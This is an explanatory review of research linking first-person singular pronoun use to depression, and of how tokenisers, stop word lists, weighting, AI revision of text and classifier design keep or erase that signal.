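Withdrawal may be easier to detect in ordinary messages, because they are a form of social contact. Tuck and colleagues cite a study of text messages in which people whose depressive symptoms increased also used fewer affiliation words over the same period. Withdrawal could well explain this change, but not why depressed people say "I" more when everyone is asked to describe a sad memory.

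### Talking about oneself to get attention

The last explanation is that some people find it hard to be alone and try to get friendly attention by telling others a lot about themselves, so they say "I" often. They may also be more prone to depression, perhaps because their behaviour drives others away. In their paper on anxiety, Stade and colleagues describe a similar process in people who are already depressed, who tend to share negative things unasked and seek so much reassurance that others become annoyed. If this explanation is right, people with an attention-seeking style should say "I" more even when they are no more depressed than others, and the difference should be largest when they have an audience.

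The main evidence comes from Zimmermann, Wolf and colleagues (2013), in *The way we refer to ourselves reflects how we relate to others*. They counted pronouns in interviews with 103 women and 15 men, 99 of whom were patients at a psychotherapy clinic. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered the participants' relationships, their past and how they saw themselves. Popular Science's *Me, Me, Me* reports that people who used more first-person singular pronouns scored higher on depression and more often described themselves as seeking attention, revealing too much about themselves and being unable to spend time alone.

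People who said "we" more tended to have a style the researchers called "cold", which they interpreted as a healthy way to keep some distance while still helping others. This is another reason to doubt that "we" is simply a measure of closeness.

The British Psychological Society points out that most participants were patients and that the researchers relied on people's own descriptions of how they relate to others. Those descriptions could depend on mood. A depressed person may judge their own behaviour harshly and report that they burden other people, whatever those people think. Depression would then produce an association between pronouns and attention seeking in the study.

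Attention seeking may lead some people to use first-person singular pronouns more often, but it does not seem necessary for the association with depression. According to Stade and colleagues' paper on anxiety, early evidence suggests that the association does not always depend on whether people speak or write in private or in public. Tuck and colleagues also found the association in short texts that students typed into an online survey, where they had little attention to gain. No study described here varied the audience while keeping the topic the same.

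### Cause, symptom or topic

These explanations leave open whether saying "I" more often reflects a cause of depression, a symptom of it, or only what people are talking about. Subject matter contributes, as the gap between the sad and happy narratives shows. Tuck and colleagues assigned the type of event at random, but students still chose which sad event to describe. A student who writes about failing a course has more reason to say "I" than one who writes about a grandmother's death. If depressed students more often choose their own failures, they will say "I" more even if they would describe any given event as everyone else does. None of the memory studies described here gave everyone the same event to describe.

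The association also appeared in the teenagers' phone messages in *Neural correlates of depression-related smartphone language use in adolescents*, so it does not depend on researchers setting a topic. But the teenagers chose what to write about and to whom, so differences in subject matter could explain this result too.

If first-person singular use is a symptom of depression, it should rise and fall with the depression. The student essays studied by Rude and colleagues broadly fit this, since over the whole text formerly depressed students used the first-person singular about as often as those who had never been depressed. The smartphone paper also cites earlier work by the same team, in which girls in early adolescence used more first-person pronouns on days when their mood was lower than usual for them. Comparing each girl with herself rules out lasting differences in personality, but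 not a change of subject, since people have different things to write about on a bad day.

Experiments give clearer evidence that mood affects attention. Wood and colleagues (1990) and Sedikides (1992) found that putting people in a sad mood increased their self-focused attention, but neutral and happy moods did not.

If self-focused attention helps to cause or prolong depression, people who say "I" more should have worse symptoms later. *First-person Pronoun Use in Spoken Language as a Predictor of Future Depressive Symptoms* (Zimmermann, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2016) tested this in 29 depressed hospital patients. The 20 women and 9 men gave a video interview and filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom questionnaire, at the start of the study (Pace, 2016, *Talking about one's self predicts worsened symptom in depressed patients*). They filled in the questionnaire again when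 they left hospital and about eight months after the start. First-person singular use was not associated with symptoms at the start, but it predicted symptoms eight months later, even when the researchers controlled for patients' scores at the start or at discharge.

The lack of an association at the start is very weak evidence that none exists, because a study of 29 people would miss a true correlation of 0.13 about nine times in ten. The patients were all depressed, which narrows the range of scores and makes a correlation even harder to detect. The small sample also makes the positive result less reliable, since a significant effect in so few people is likely to be an overestimate.

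Another reason for doubt is that the studies differ on which pronouns are involved. "Me" and "my" accounted for most of the prediction, but the six-lab study found no association between depression and "my", and the 2018 memory study found its differences in "I". Zimmermann and colleagues present their evidence as preliminary. Even if larger studies confirm it, the pronouns themselves may have no effect, because a tendency to ruminate could both raise pronoun use and slow recovery.

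Research on self-distancing comes closest to testing a causal effect. People who self-distance reflect on their experiences from a more detached point of view, and they use fewer first-person pronouns and less of the present tense when they do. *My Turning Point Tells the Story* cites studies in which self-distancing reduced negative feelings in young people and adults and improved the course of depression. These findings suggest that self-focused attention can contribute to distress. But self-distancing changes how people think about an event as well as which words they use, so the findings give no reason to expect that avoiding "I" would help by itself. Himmelstein and colleagues propose that depressed people might benefit from retelling negative memories with fewer uses of "I" and positive ones with more, but their study did not test this.

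The evidence fits self-focused attention better than withdrawal or attention seeking. Low mood appears to increase self-focus, which may then prolong the low mood, and the pronouns are a by-product. The theory assumes that people see themselves mainly as separate individuals, which may be less true in some cultures. The existing data cannot separate rumination from depression or from negative emotionality, a broader proneness to distress, because these occur together in the same people. The data also cannot separate how depressed people describe an event from which events they choose to describe. A study could make both distinctions by asking everyone to write about the same event and measuring depression, rumination and negative emotionality several times as symptoms change.

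## How preprocessing removes or keeps pronouns

People with depression say "I" more often, but a model can use this difference only if the pronouns remain in the text it receives. Researchers may remove them unintentionally, because some software drops "I" by default when it splits text into tokens, and ready-made stop lists differ in which words they remove. Some writers also have a language model revise their text before any researcher sees it, which may remove pronouns too.

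### One sentence in four pipelines

The invented sentence "I'm sure it's my fault and I can't tell them" contains three first-person singular pronouns, counting the "I" in "I'm". The table shows what remains of the sentence after each of four common preprocessing set-ups, with all text in lower case.

| Set-up | Tokens left | Number of tokens | First-person singular pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn's default, no stop list | sure, it, my, fault, and, can, tell, them | 8 | 1 |
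| NLTK's tokeniser and stop list | 'm, sure, 's, fault, ca, n't, tell | 7 | 0 |
| The same, with pronouns taken off the stop list | i, 'm, sure, it, 's, my, fault, i, ca, n't, tell, them | 12 | 3 |
| BERT's tokeniser | i, ', m, sure, it, ', s, my, fault, and, i, can, ', t, tell, them | 16 | 3 |

The first set-up uses scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library for the programming language Python. Its *CountVectorizer* tool turns texts into word counts. According to the documentation, the tool by default splits text at punctuation and keeps only tokens of two or more characters. It therefore splits "I'm" into "i" and "m" and drops both. It splits "can't" into "can" and "t" and keeps only "can", so the negation is also lost.

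By default, the tool drops "I" even though it uses no stop list unless the researcher asks for one. A researcher can therefore truthfully report removing no stop words and still have no column for "I". The default keeps "my", but of these two words, only "I" was associated with depression in the six-lab study. Writers who leave out apostrophes are a partial exception, because "im" has two letters and gets its own column.

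Changing one setting fixes this by making single characters count as tokens. Scikit-learn's user guide, *Feature extraction*, changes it in one of its examples. The sentence would then yield 13 tokens, including "i" twice.

The second set-up uses NLTK, the Natural Language Toolkit, another Python library. Its tokeniser splits contractions into their grammatical parts. In one of NLTK's examples, "they'll" becomes "they" and "'ll". Under the rules in the source code (Tan and Aarsen, *Source code for nltk.tokenize.destructive*), the sentence becomes 13 tokens. The stop list then removes "and" and all the pronouns.

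The stop word list leaves one trace of the first person, the fragment "'m", which in English almost always follows "I". A model could learn to use "'m" in place of the missing pronoun, but only for people who write "I'm", because "I" and "am" are both on the list.

Capitalization and apostrophe style also affect which tokens remain. The words on NLTK's list are all in lower case, as Packt's *filtering out stopwords names and numbers* points out, so a capital "I" stays in the text unless the program converts everything to lower case first. Without that step, "my" is still removed, except where it is capitalized at the start of a sentence. Tan and Aarsen's code makes a curly apostrophe a separate token, which turns "can’t" into "can", an apostrophe and "t" instead of "ca" and "n't". The same sentence can therefore produce different tokens depending on which apostrophe the writer's keyboard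 inserts.

In the third set-up, the researcher removes the pronouns from the stop list before using it, as Aguirre and colleagues did for the stress survey. The example then loses only "and". If the researcher removes only the first-person singular pronouns from the list, the example also loses "it" and "them", which leaves ten tokens.

The last row shows the version of BERT that ignores capital letters. It splits off each apostrophe but discards nothing, and it adds a marker at each end of the text. "Can", the apostrophe and "t" stay next to each other, so the model can learn from context that together they mean "cannot". It may split rare words into several pieces, but pronouns are common enough to have their own tokens. However, if the text has already been through a cleaning script meant for word counts, BERT receives only the seven tokens in the second row and cannot recover the rest.

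### Why stop lists disagree

A different stop list could have left different tokens in the second set-up. *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compared 52 English lists from search engines, programming libraries and articles. The lists ranged from 24 to 988 words. Of the 2,066 different words they contained, only 64 (3.1%) appeared in more than 80% of the lists, and 807 appeared in just one. So when researchers report only that they "removed stop words", readers cannot tell which words were removed or whether they included pronouns.

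Many of the stop word lists are also copies or extensions of others. Scikit-learn took its list from the Glasgow Information Retrieval Group. Other researchers added 18 words to the Glasgow list, and two more libraries, gensim and spaCy, adopted the longer list. Nothman and colleagues found no record of how the Glasgow group had chosen its words. Scikit-learn's maintainers did not know either, and could not justify using the list.

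The history of that list shows that defaults can be chosen with little thought. The contributor who added it in July 2010 left it switched off because it had not improved accuracy in classifying texts. Another contributor had it switched on that November, arguing that removing stop words was a reasonable default, and the developers switched it off again in March 2012. They had removed "computer" from the list in 2011, but "system" and "cry" were still there when Nothman and colleagues examined it. Deleting "cry" clearly loses useful information when looking for depression. In the current documentation, the developers still warn of "several known issues" with the list and advise users to consider an alternative.

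Even a carefully documented stop word list reflects the purpose it was made for. Snowball's *An English stop word list*, which comes with a set of tools for search engines, begins with "i", "me", "my" and "myself". A comment explains that the list omits "mine" because of its other meaning, as in "coal-mine". This makes sense for a search engine, but a depression study that uses the list would remove the pronoun from "it's my fault" and keep it in "the fault is mine".

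Some stop word lists treat pronouns inconsistently. The textbook chapter *Stop words* notes that the list from SMART, a search system developed at Cornell University in the 1960s, contains "he's" but not "she's". It suggests that the list came from counts of frequent words in texts that were more often about men. If the tokeniser keeps contractions whole, filtering with this list will remove slightly more words from a text about a brother than from the same text about a sister.

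Many lists also do not match the tokenisers they come with. Most contain "not", but the tokenisers in NLTK, spaCy and Stanford's CoreNLP also produce "n't", which only CoreNLP's list contained in the audit (spaCy has since added it). Without "n't" on the list, stop word removal deletes the negation from "I do not sleep" but not from "I don't sleep". Lists such as Snowball's include "can't" and "i'm" as whole words, which never match the fragments "n't" and "'m". Scikit-learn's list includes "i", but its tokeniser drops the word before the list is applied.

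Nothman and colleagues suggest adapting the stop list to the tokeniser, for example by running the list through the tokeniser so that contractions in the list are split the same way as those in the text. This would make the results more consistent, but it would not help detect depression. With Snowball's list and NLTK's tokeniser, it would add "'m" to the list and so remove the only remaining part of "I'm" from the example. A researcher who wants to keep pronouns has to take them and the fragments of their contractions off the list.

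### How deletion changes the remaining rates

First-person singular use is a share, so it depends on how many words are in the text as well as how many of them are pronouns. Even splitting the text differently changes it. The three pronouns in the example are 30% of the words if each contraction counts as one word, but 23% of NLTK's 13 tokens. Deleting other words pushes the share up:

share after deletion = original share ÷ (1 − share of words deleted)

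When a program keeps pronouns but deletes other stop words, pronouns become a larger share of the remaining text, and the increase is greater for people who use more articles, prepositions and auxiliaries. Suppose two people each write 1,000 words, 60 of them first-person singular pronouns, and the program deletes 350 other words from one text and 450 from the other. First-person singular pronouns made up 6% of both texts, but they now make up 9.2% of the first (60 out of 650) and 10.9% of the second (60 out of 550). If the program deleted the same proportion of every text, all the shares would rise by the same factor and comparisons between people would not change.

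That artificial gap of 1.7 percentage points is large compared with the effect of depression. In the earlier worked example, depressed people averaged 5.5% and others 5.0%. Deleting 400 words in every 1,000 would widen this half-point difference to about 0.8 points.

A stop list can remove most of the words in a text. In the fairy tales analysed in *Stop words*, three common lists removed over half the words, and the longest of them, with 1,298 entries, removed over 80%. Shorter tales lost a smaller proportion than longer ones. If the same holds for posts or survey answers, length alone will change the apparent pronoun rate.

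The effect is more drastic when the stop word list includes pronouns and the researcher runs LIWC afterwards. LIWC finds no "I", "me" or "my", so its first-person singular category is zero for everyone, which is at least easy to notice. Snowball's list, however, omits "mine", so LIWC would still count that word, and a researcher might mistake the low, erratic rate for a real measurement. Categories for articles, auxiliaries and negations have the same problem.

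Removing stop words raises the rates of content-word categories because it lowers the total word count. If a program deletes half of a text's words but none of those about sadness, a rate of 1% for sadness words becomes 2%. Researchers can't compare that rate with rates from studies that used whole texts.

A researcher can easily avoid these problems by calculating LIWC's categories and any pronoun rates from the original text, removing stop words only from a separate copy used for the word counts, and giving the model both sets of features.

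### How weighting and cut-offs reduce common words

Even without a stop list, standard TF-IDF weighting leaves pronouns with little weight. Scikit-learn uses a milder formula by default:

weight = count × (ln((1 + number of texts) ÷ (1 + number of texts with the word)) + 1)

The 1 added at the end of the formula keeps the weight of even the most common words above zero. In a collection of 1,000 texts, suppose "my" occurs in 900 and "hopeless" in 10. One use of "my" then has a weight of 1.11 and one use of "hopeless" has a weight of 5.51, about five times as much. Under the standard formula, it would be about 44 times as much. Two studies that report using TF-IDF may therefore give pronouns very different weights.

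Scikit-learn then rescales the weights in each text by dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares. This makes the value for "my" depend on the other words in the text, much as deletion does. If a text contained only three uses of "my" and one of "hopeless", the value for "my" would be 0.52. Adding one other word as rare as "hopeless" would lower it to 0.39, even though the writer had used "my" just as often.

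A logistic regression can partly make up for small values by giving "my" a larger coefficient. But the usual settings penalise large coefficients to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the training texts, so words with small values are still at a disadvantage.

Frequency cut-offs can remove the pronoun altogether. Scikit-learn users can exclude words that occur in more than a chosen share of the texts, and the suggested limit for detecting stop words automatically is between 70% and 100%. With a limit of 80%, "my" would disappear from the collection above. The same limit might keep it in a mixture of diaries and news reports, where a smaller share of texts contain it. Such a cut-off is most likely to delete first-person pronouns when nearly everyone is writing about themselves, which is also when Tackman and colleagues found the association with depression.

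Limiting the vocabulary size keeps the most frequent words, so it tends to keep pronouns. Recording only whether a word occurs keeps the column for "my" but gives the same value to someone who wrote it once and someone who wrote it twenty times. This discards most of the information the column could provide about depression, because the groups differ in how often they use these words, and almost everyone uses them at least once in all but very short texts.

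### Why topic modellers delete stop words

Researchers who use topic models have a more specific reason to remove common words. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, such as "museum", "gallery" and "paintings", and describes each text as a mixture of these topics, which researchers can use as features for predicting depression. Because nobody supplies the topics in advance, the researcher has to work out what each one is about from its most probable words. If "the", "and" and "I" are the most probable words in every topic, the topics are hard to tell apart.

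About 500 common words made up 40% to 50% of the text in the two collections studied by Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno (2017) in *Pulling Out the Stops*. The worry is that so many words unrelated to any subject will keep a topic model from finding patterns in the rest.

Schofield and colleagues tested whether stop words interfere with the training of topic models, using American presidents' State of the Union addresses and a sample of New York Times articles. They trained some models on text without stop words and others on the full text. They then made another version of the full-text models by deleting the stop words after training and recalculating the topics. If stop words interfere with training, deleting them beforehand should give clearly better topics than deleting them afterwards.

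Whether the researchers deleted stop words before or after training made little difference. One test used the most probable words of each topic to identify the main topic of an article. With 50 topics from the newspaper articles, this succeeded 47.1% of the time when stop words stayed in, 69.4% when the researchers deleted them before training and 69.9% when they deleted them afterwards. The models were also about equally good at predicting the words of new articles. Deleting stop words beforehand gave slightly better results on some other measures, and the researchers had the impression that common content words came out less well when stop words were present. Adding less frequent words to the stop word list brought little further benefit.

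Researchers can get readable topics without deleting pronouns by training on the full text and hiding the stop words when they inspect the results. Schofield and colleagues cite earlier work in which a suitable setting led the model to group most stop words into a few separate topics. In personal writing, such a topic might serve as a rough measure of first-person language, although their experiments did not test this.

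The study is of limited use for depression research because news articles and presidential addresses contain little personal writing, and the tests measured how well the models captured subject matter. The results show that deleting stop words early is mostly unnecessary for finding topics, but the tests did not measure how much pronouns help predict a writer's mental state.

### Text that a language model has revised

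Some pronouns disappear before the researcher receives the text, because the writer has asked a language model to improve it. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. It used 300 personal stories in English, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit, written recollections and transcribed oral histories. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rewrote every story under three instructions, producing 2,700 new versions. The instructions were to improve the story and keep its meaning, to improve it and keep the author's voice and emotional tone, and simply to rewrite it.

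Under the first instruction, the density of first-person pronouns fell by an average of 8.6%. The share of function words fell by 8.4% and contractions by 31%, while emotion words rose by 14%. All three models changed these features in the same direction. One rewrite changed a speaker's opening from "I'm the chief financial officer" to "As the Chief Financial Officer", removing one pronoun without losing information.

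Asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced its effect on pronouns by only about 10% to 15%, compared with about 55% for emotion words. Van Nuenen suggests that such instructions are better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them. A writer who asks for light edits may therefore get back a text that sounds familiar but uses "I" less often.

Van Nuenen reports a d of −0.57, which is not comparable with the d of about 0.26 between depressed and non-depressed people. It compares each story with its own rewrite and divides by the spread of those changes, not by the spread between people. The percentage is more useful. A fall of 8.6% would take a depressed person with an average first-person singular use of 5.5% down to 5.0%, the average for people without depression in the worked example. This assumes that singular pronouns fall as much as first-person pronouns in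 general.

If everyone revised their texts in this way, most of the difference would remain, since the averages would fall to about 5.0% and 4.6%. The problem is greater if only some people do, because a program would then give lower estimates of depression to those who use a language model, whether or not they are less depressed. Van Nuenen's study did not measure depression, so it cannot show whether depressed people ask for such revisions more or less often than others.

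Other kinds of writing may lose far more pronouns. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three language models revise 86 students' essays about self-driving cars, using an expert's comments on each essay. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions and by 31% to 56% when told to make minimal edits. When the students revised their own essays from the same comments, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

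These figures cover all pronouns, including "it" and "they", so they do not show how much first-person singular use fell. The fall may have been so much larger than in van Nuenen's stories because people can leave themselves out of an argument about cars more easily than out of a story about their own lives. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on a language model had about half as many pronouns as those by people who had no access to one. But participants chose how much to rely on the model, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of people who chose to rely on it heavily.

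Revision can also change what a stop list removes later. In one of van Nuenen's examples, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". NLTK's tokeniser splits the original into "I", "ca", "n't", "stop" and "crying", and its stop list removes only "I". The tokeniser splits "cannot" into "can" and "not", which are both on the stop list, so only "stop" and "crying" remain from the revised version.

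Researchers usually cannot tell from a post whether AI revised or transcribed it. Van Nuenen recommends that people who collect texts record this, along with the tool used. Without such records, a model trained on older posts, such as the Reddit data Trotzek and colleagues used in 2018, may underestimate depression in people who now use AI to revise their posts, because it learned how first-person singular pronouns relate to depression from text written without these tools.

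## What classifiers learn from pronouns and other function words

A classifier may not use "I" even when the word is kept in the text, because depressed people also use other words more often, and those may provide the same information. Researchers can look at the weight a model gives to "I", or they can remove the pronouns and measure how much worse the predictions become. The two methods can give different results, because other words may make up for the loss of a word with a large weight.

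### How a linear model gives "I" a weight

Logistic regression can start with a weight of zero for every word, so at first it gives all texts the same probability of depression, say 0.5. It then compares these probabilities with the labels, which are 1 for depressed and 0 for not depressed. It changes the weight of "I" in proportion to this sum over all training texts:

sum of (label − predicted probability) × standardised rate of "I"

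A depressed writer whose rate of "I" is one standard deviation above average adds 0.5 to the sum, and a non-depressed writer with the same rate subtracts 0.5. If depressed writers use "I" more, the sum is positive and the weight rises. The weight keeps rising until the sum reaches zero or, with the usual settings, balances the penalty on large weights.

The predicted probabilities also depend on every other word in the model. If "feel" has already raised the estimates for the same people, there is less error left for "I" to correct, and its weight stays smaller. The effect is easiest to calculate in a linear regression that predicts depression scores from two standardised word rates:

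weight of "I" = (a − b × c) ÷ (1 − c²)

Here a is the correlation between "I" and depression, b is the correlation between "feel" and depression, and c is the correlation between "I" and "feel". Suppose a is 0.13, b is 0.15 and c is 0.5 (b and c are invented). The weight of "I" is then 0.07 and the weight of "feel" is 0.11. If a researcher deletes "feel", the weight of "I" rises to 0.13, although nobody's use of "I" has changed. If a stop list deletes "I" instead, the weight of "feel" rises to 0.15. The correlation between the model's predictions and the depression scores then falls only from 0.16 to 0.15, because "I" added little to the predictions that "feel" did not already provide.

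The counts of function words are particularly strongly correlated because grammar ties the words together, as with "I" and "am". The classifier's penalty on large weights then divides the weight between them. The penalty usually adds up the squares of the weights, so giving two words with identical counts a weight of 0.5 each incurs half the penalty of giving one of them a weight of 1. A researcher who looks only at the weight of "I" may therefore underestimate how much the model relies on first-person writing.

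### Studies that kept pronouns on purpose

Several research teams have kept pronouns because of the link with depression, but they have rarely published a comparison with and without them. For *Machine Learning-based Approach for Depression Detection in Twitter*, AlSagri and Ykhlef (2020) collected more than 300,000 tweets from 111 users, 67 of whom had disclosed a diagnosis of depression. They deleted stop words from the tweets, with a setting to keep or delete first-person pronouns. They write that they tried all combinations of settings, but they kept the pronouns in every result for which they list the settings.

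Their best model classified 82.5% of users correctly. Their reported accuracies differ by multiples of 2.5 percentage points, as they would with a test set of 40 people. A test that small could easily have missed the contribution of a few pronouns, even if they had reported the comparison.

Tshimula, Chikhaoui and Wang (2021), in *COVID-19*, also deleted stop words but kept pronouns when they analyzed Canadian tweets from the first months of the pandemic. "I" was among the top fifteen words in four of the five depression-related topics they print. They did not test whether keeping "I" improved the predictions. They identified signs of depression from the topics people wrote about, without diagnoses or questionnaires, so their results cannot show whether "I" helps to find people who are depressed.

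*Assessing ML Classification Algorithms and NLP Techniques for Depression Detection* (Lorenzoni, Tavares and colleagues, 2024) compares texts with and without stop words. The texts come from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 English interviews conducted by an animated character called Ellie. Classification got worse when the researchers removed a custom list of stop words, so they left the words in. The paper gives no figures for the comparison and does not include the list.

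The pronouns may have had little to do with this result. Many of the model's features were sentiment scores for the answers to particular questions, and deleting the words on a list that contains "not" would turn "not happy" into "happy". The text also included Ellie's questions, so the deletion changed the interviewer's words as well as the participant's. Lorenzoni and colleagues gave their models the frequency of first-person words as a possible feature, counting "we" and "us" along with "I", but none of the best models they list used it. Those models relied on features such as response time, speech speed and noun frequency.

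The test set contained only 37 interviews, so each one accounts for 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. The study gives reason to test stop-word removal before adopting it, but it does not show how much "I" contributes.

### Grammar in the eRisk posts

Bucur, Podină and Dinu (2021), in *A Psychologically Informed Part-of-Speech Analysis of Depression in Social Media*, trained a model on grammar alone. They used the 2018 eRisk data, including the test set, for a total of about 90,000 Reddit posts by 214 users who had reported a diagnosis and over 985,000 posts by 1,493 other users. A program labelled each word with its part of speech, such as noun, verb or pronoun. The frequencies of these labels, and a few measures that combined them, were the inputs to a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

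The researchers calculated Shapley values to find out which features mattered. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

Suppose a model's average estimate is 20%. The estimate rises to 30% given only that a post uses "I" often, to 36% given only that it contains no proper nouns, and to 40% given both. Frequent use of "I" adds 10 points when it is considered first and 4 when it is considered second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7 points. The absence of proper nouns adds 16 points when considered first and 10 when considered second, so its value is 13. The two values add up to the 20 points between the average estimate and the final one. Like a regression weight, the Shapley value of "I" depends on which other features the model has.

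In a sample of 1,500 posts, the absence of proper nouns contributed most to the model classifying a post as depressed. Frequent first-person singular pronouns, infrequent "we" and a high ratio of pronouns to nouns also made that classification more likely. Bucur and colleagues show the values only in a graph, so the sizes of these contributions are not available.

The result for proper nouns probably reflects subject matter, since people who discuss politics name politicians. Words such as "trump", "government" and "vote" were typical of the comparison group, while "therapist", "boyfriend" and "mom" were typical of the users with a diagnosis.

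The researchers measured singular pronouns as a share of all first-person pronouns, not of all words, so a post with one "I" and no "we" scores 100%, the same as a post with twenty "I"s and no "we". The shares of "I" and "we" add up to 100% in any post that contains either, so high "I" and low "we" are one finding, though the Shapley values divide its importance between two features.

Shapley values explain a model's predictions even when those predictions are poor, as they were here. The model's macro F1 on the test posts was 0.52. Labeling every post "not depressed" would have scored about 0.48 if about 8% of the test posts came from depressed users, as in the full dataset.

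The depressed users' posts contained more pronouns but fewer other function words. A feature that counts all function words together would therefore partly hide both differences.

### Replacing LIWC's categories with decoys

A feature can describe how depressed people talk without improving a model's predictions. In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (July 2026), Yeh, Chandra and colleagues measured both the descriptive and the predictive value of LIWC features in two English and three Chinese collections of recorded speech. They built models without LIWC, then added all its categories and compared the results.

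One set of models combined features from a speech-recognition network with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each sentence. The other set used WhiSPA, a speech model trained to capture meaning and psychological content as well as sound. The researchers trained two similar classifiers, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, and averaged their results. They always tested the models on people whose data they had not used in training.

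An improvement could come from the extra columns rather than from what they measure, so the researchers also replaced LIWC with three kinds of decoy:

- **Rotated:** they mixed the categories into new columns that kept nearly all the information, but no column stood for "I" any more.
- **Shuffled:** they gave each person the complete LIWC profile of someone else.
- **Random:** they drew each value separately from the values that occurred in that category.

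If LIWC features help because they capture how each person talks, the real features should clearly outperform shuffled and random ones. The table compares the size of the pronoun difference with the change in macro F1 from adding the real features.

| Dataset | People | Difference in first-person singular use, d (95% interval) | Change in macro F1, speech and sentence features | Change in macro F1, WhiSPA |
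|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ (English) | 189 | 0.36 (0.04 to 0.68) | +0.012 | −0.021 |
| E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) | +0.006 | +0.026 |
| EATD (Chinese) | 162 | −0.06 (−0.49 to 0.37) | −0.008 | −0.024 |
| MODMA (Chinese) | 52 | −0.18 (−0.82 to 0.36) | −0.003 | −0.005 |
| PDCH (Chinese) | 99 | 0.02 (−0.35 to 0.40) | +0.004 | −0.014 |

Depressed people used more first-person singular pronouns in both English datasets, and the difference was slightly larger than expected from the large syntheses. The estimates for the three Chinese datasets were close to zero or uncertain. Even in English, adding LIWC changed macro F1 very little, and in DAIC-WOZ it made the WhiSPA models worse.

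On average, the real LIWC features raised macro F1 by 0.002 in the first set of models and lowered it by 0.008 in the WhiSPA models. In the first set, they scored 0.008 higher than the shuffled features and 0.006 higher than the random features. In the WhiSPA models, they scored 0.001 and 0.003 lower, respectively. The largest gap, 0.024, was between the real and rotated features in the WhiSPA models, but Yeh and colleagues caution that this may reflect how the classifiers handle the mixed columns rather than the value of the named categories.

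None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but this means little because the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.0625 with only five datasets. The small size of the differences is more informative. When the researchers applied the same procedure to the sentence embeddings, the real embeddings beat the shuffled ones by 0.082, about ten times the best result for LIWC. But this comparison favors the embeddings, because the researchers added them to speech features alone, while they added LIWC to models that already included the embeddings or WhiSPA.

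The sentence embeddings may already have contained what LIWC measures, including the use of "I". The study does not confirm this, because a simple linear model predicting LIWC's categories from the other features did worse on average than guessing the mean. The extra columns, around 100 of them, may also have added more noise than information, since most of the datasets had fewer than 200 people. The pronoun difference was small to begin with.

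The experiment replaced LIWC as a whole, so it cannot isolate the contribution of "I". A helpful pronoun category might have offset harmful ones. Shuffling only the "I" column would measure its contribution. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat a group difference in a feature as proof that a model needs that feature.

### How neural models use "I" in context

"I never felt better" and "I have no control" have the same pronoun count, but BERT represents the "I" in each differently because each layer adds information from the surrounding words.

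Ren, Burkhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Representations of First-person Pronouns for Prediction of Depression Symptom Severity*, tested whether these representations help predict depression. They predicted whether a client's weekly PHQ-9 score was 10 or more, using messages that 94 clients of the online therapy company Talkspace had sent to their therapists. The language model was MentalBERT, a version of BERT further trained on Reddit posts about mental health.

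A classifier normally predicts from the representation of the special token that BERT adds at the start of each text. The researchers instead used the average representation of "I", or of "I", "me", "my", "myself" and "mine" together. They trained a classifier on each version, first with MentalBERT frozen and then with fine-tuning, which also adjusts MentalBERT to the task. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

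| Input to the classifier | MentalBERT frozen | MentalBERT fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Special token at the start | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Average of "I" | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Average of all five pronouns | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Both pronoun versions did significantly better than the special token when the model was frozen, but the differences were no longer significant after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning apparently puts the same information into the special token, so a researcher who can fine-tune the model gains little from singling out the pronouns.

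Counting the pronouns was much less successful. A logistic regression on LIWC's first-person singular category alone had an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Clients with more severe symptoms used more of these pronouns over all the messages. But in the messages Ren and colleagues used for training and testing, use dipped around a score of 10, the cutoff between the groups. Pronoun use also rose slightly on weeks when clients reported enjoying themselves more, which would wrongly count as a sign of depression in a simple tally.

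The representation of "I" contains information from the surrounding text, so its success does not prove that the pronoun itself is special. The researchers did not test a representation of "the" or an average of all tokens in the same way. When a message contained no "I", they inserted one at the beginning, and the results for all messages were about as good as for those in which the client had written the word. A representation of "I" can evidently summarize the text around it.

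The training and test data also came from the same clients, with earlier weeks used for training and the latest week for testing. The model may therefore have learned some clients' writing habits, and it could do worse on new clients.

### Preprocessing for pre-trained models

Evidence is mixed on whether heavy cleaning harms pre-trained models, which learned from ordinary text. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *Is text preprocessing still worth the time?*, applied three common preprocessing techniques, alone and in combination, to four datasets and trained nine models on the results. The choice of technique changed accuracy by up to 25%, with the largest change for XLNet, a model related to BERT, on film reviews. With suitable preprocessing, a simple word-count classifier sometimes beat the best pre-trained model by 2%. An earlier study they describe, on Indonesian reports about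 drains and flooding, found that preprocessing hardly affected most models that used BERT.

These results suggest that preprocessing can still matter, but classifying film reviews and flood reports requires different information from detecting depression. For example, most of the words that reveal whether a reviewer liked a film are not pronouns.

*Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using Expressive Narrative Stories* (2024) trained BERT and MentalBERT to separate posts in a Reddit forum on anxiety and depression from other posts, keeping all stop words. It then deleted prominent topic words from the test posts, which is roughly the opposite of removing stop words. In its example, "i have very good relationship with my friend" became "i have very good with my". When the other posts were also personal stories, BERT's accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.3%. The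 models therefore did not depend on those few topic words, but they may not have relied on pronouns either, because thousands of other content words remained. The study did not test the effect of deleting pronouns.

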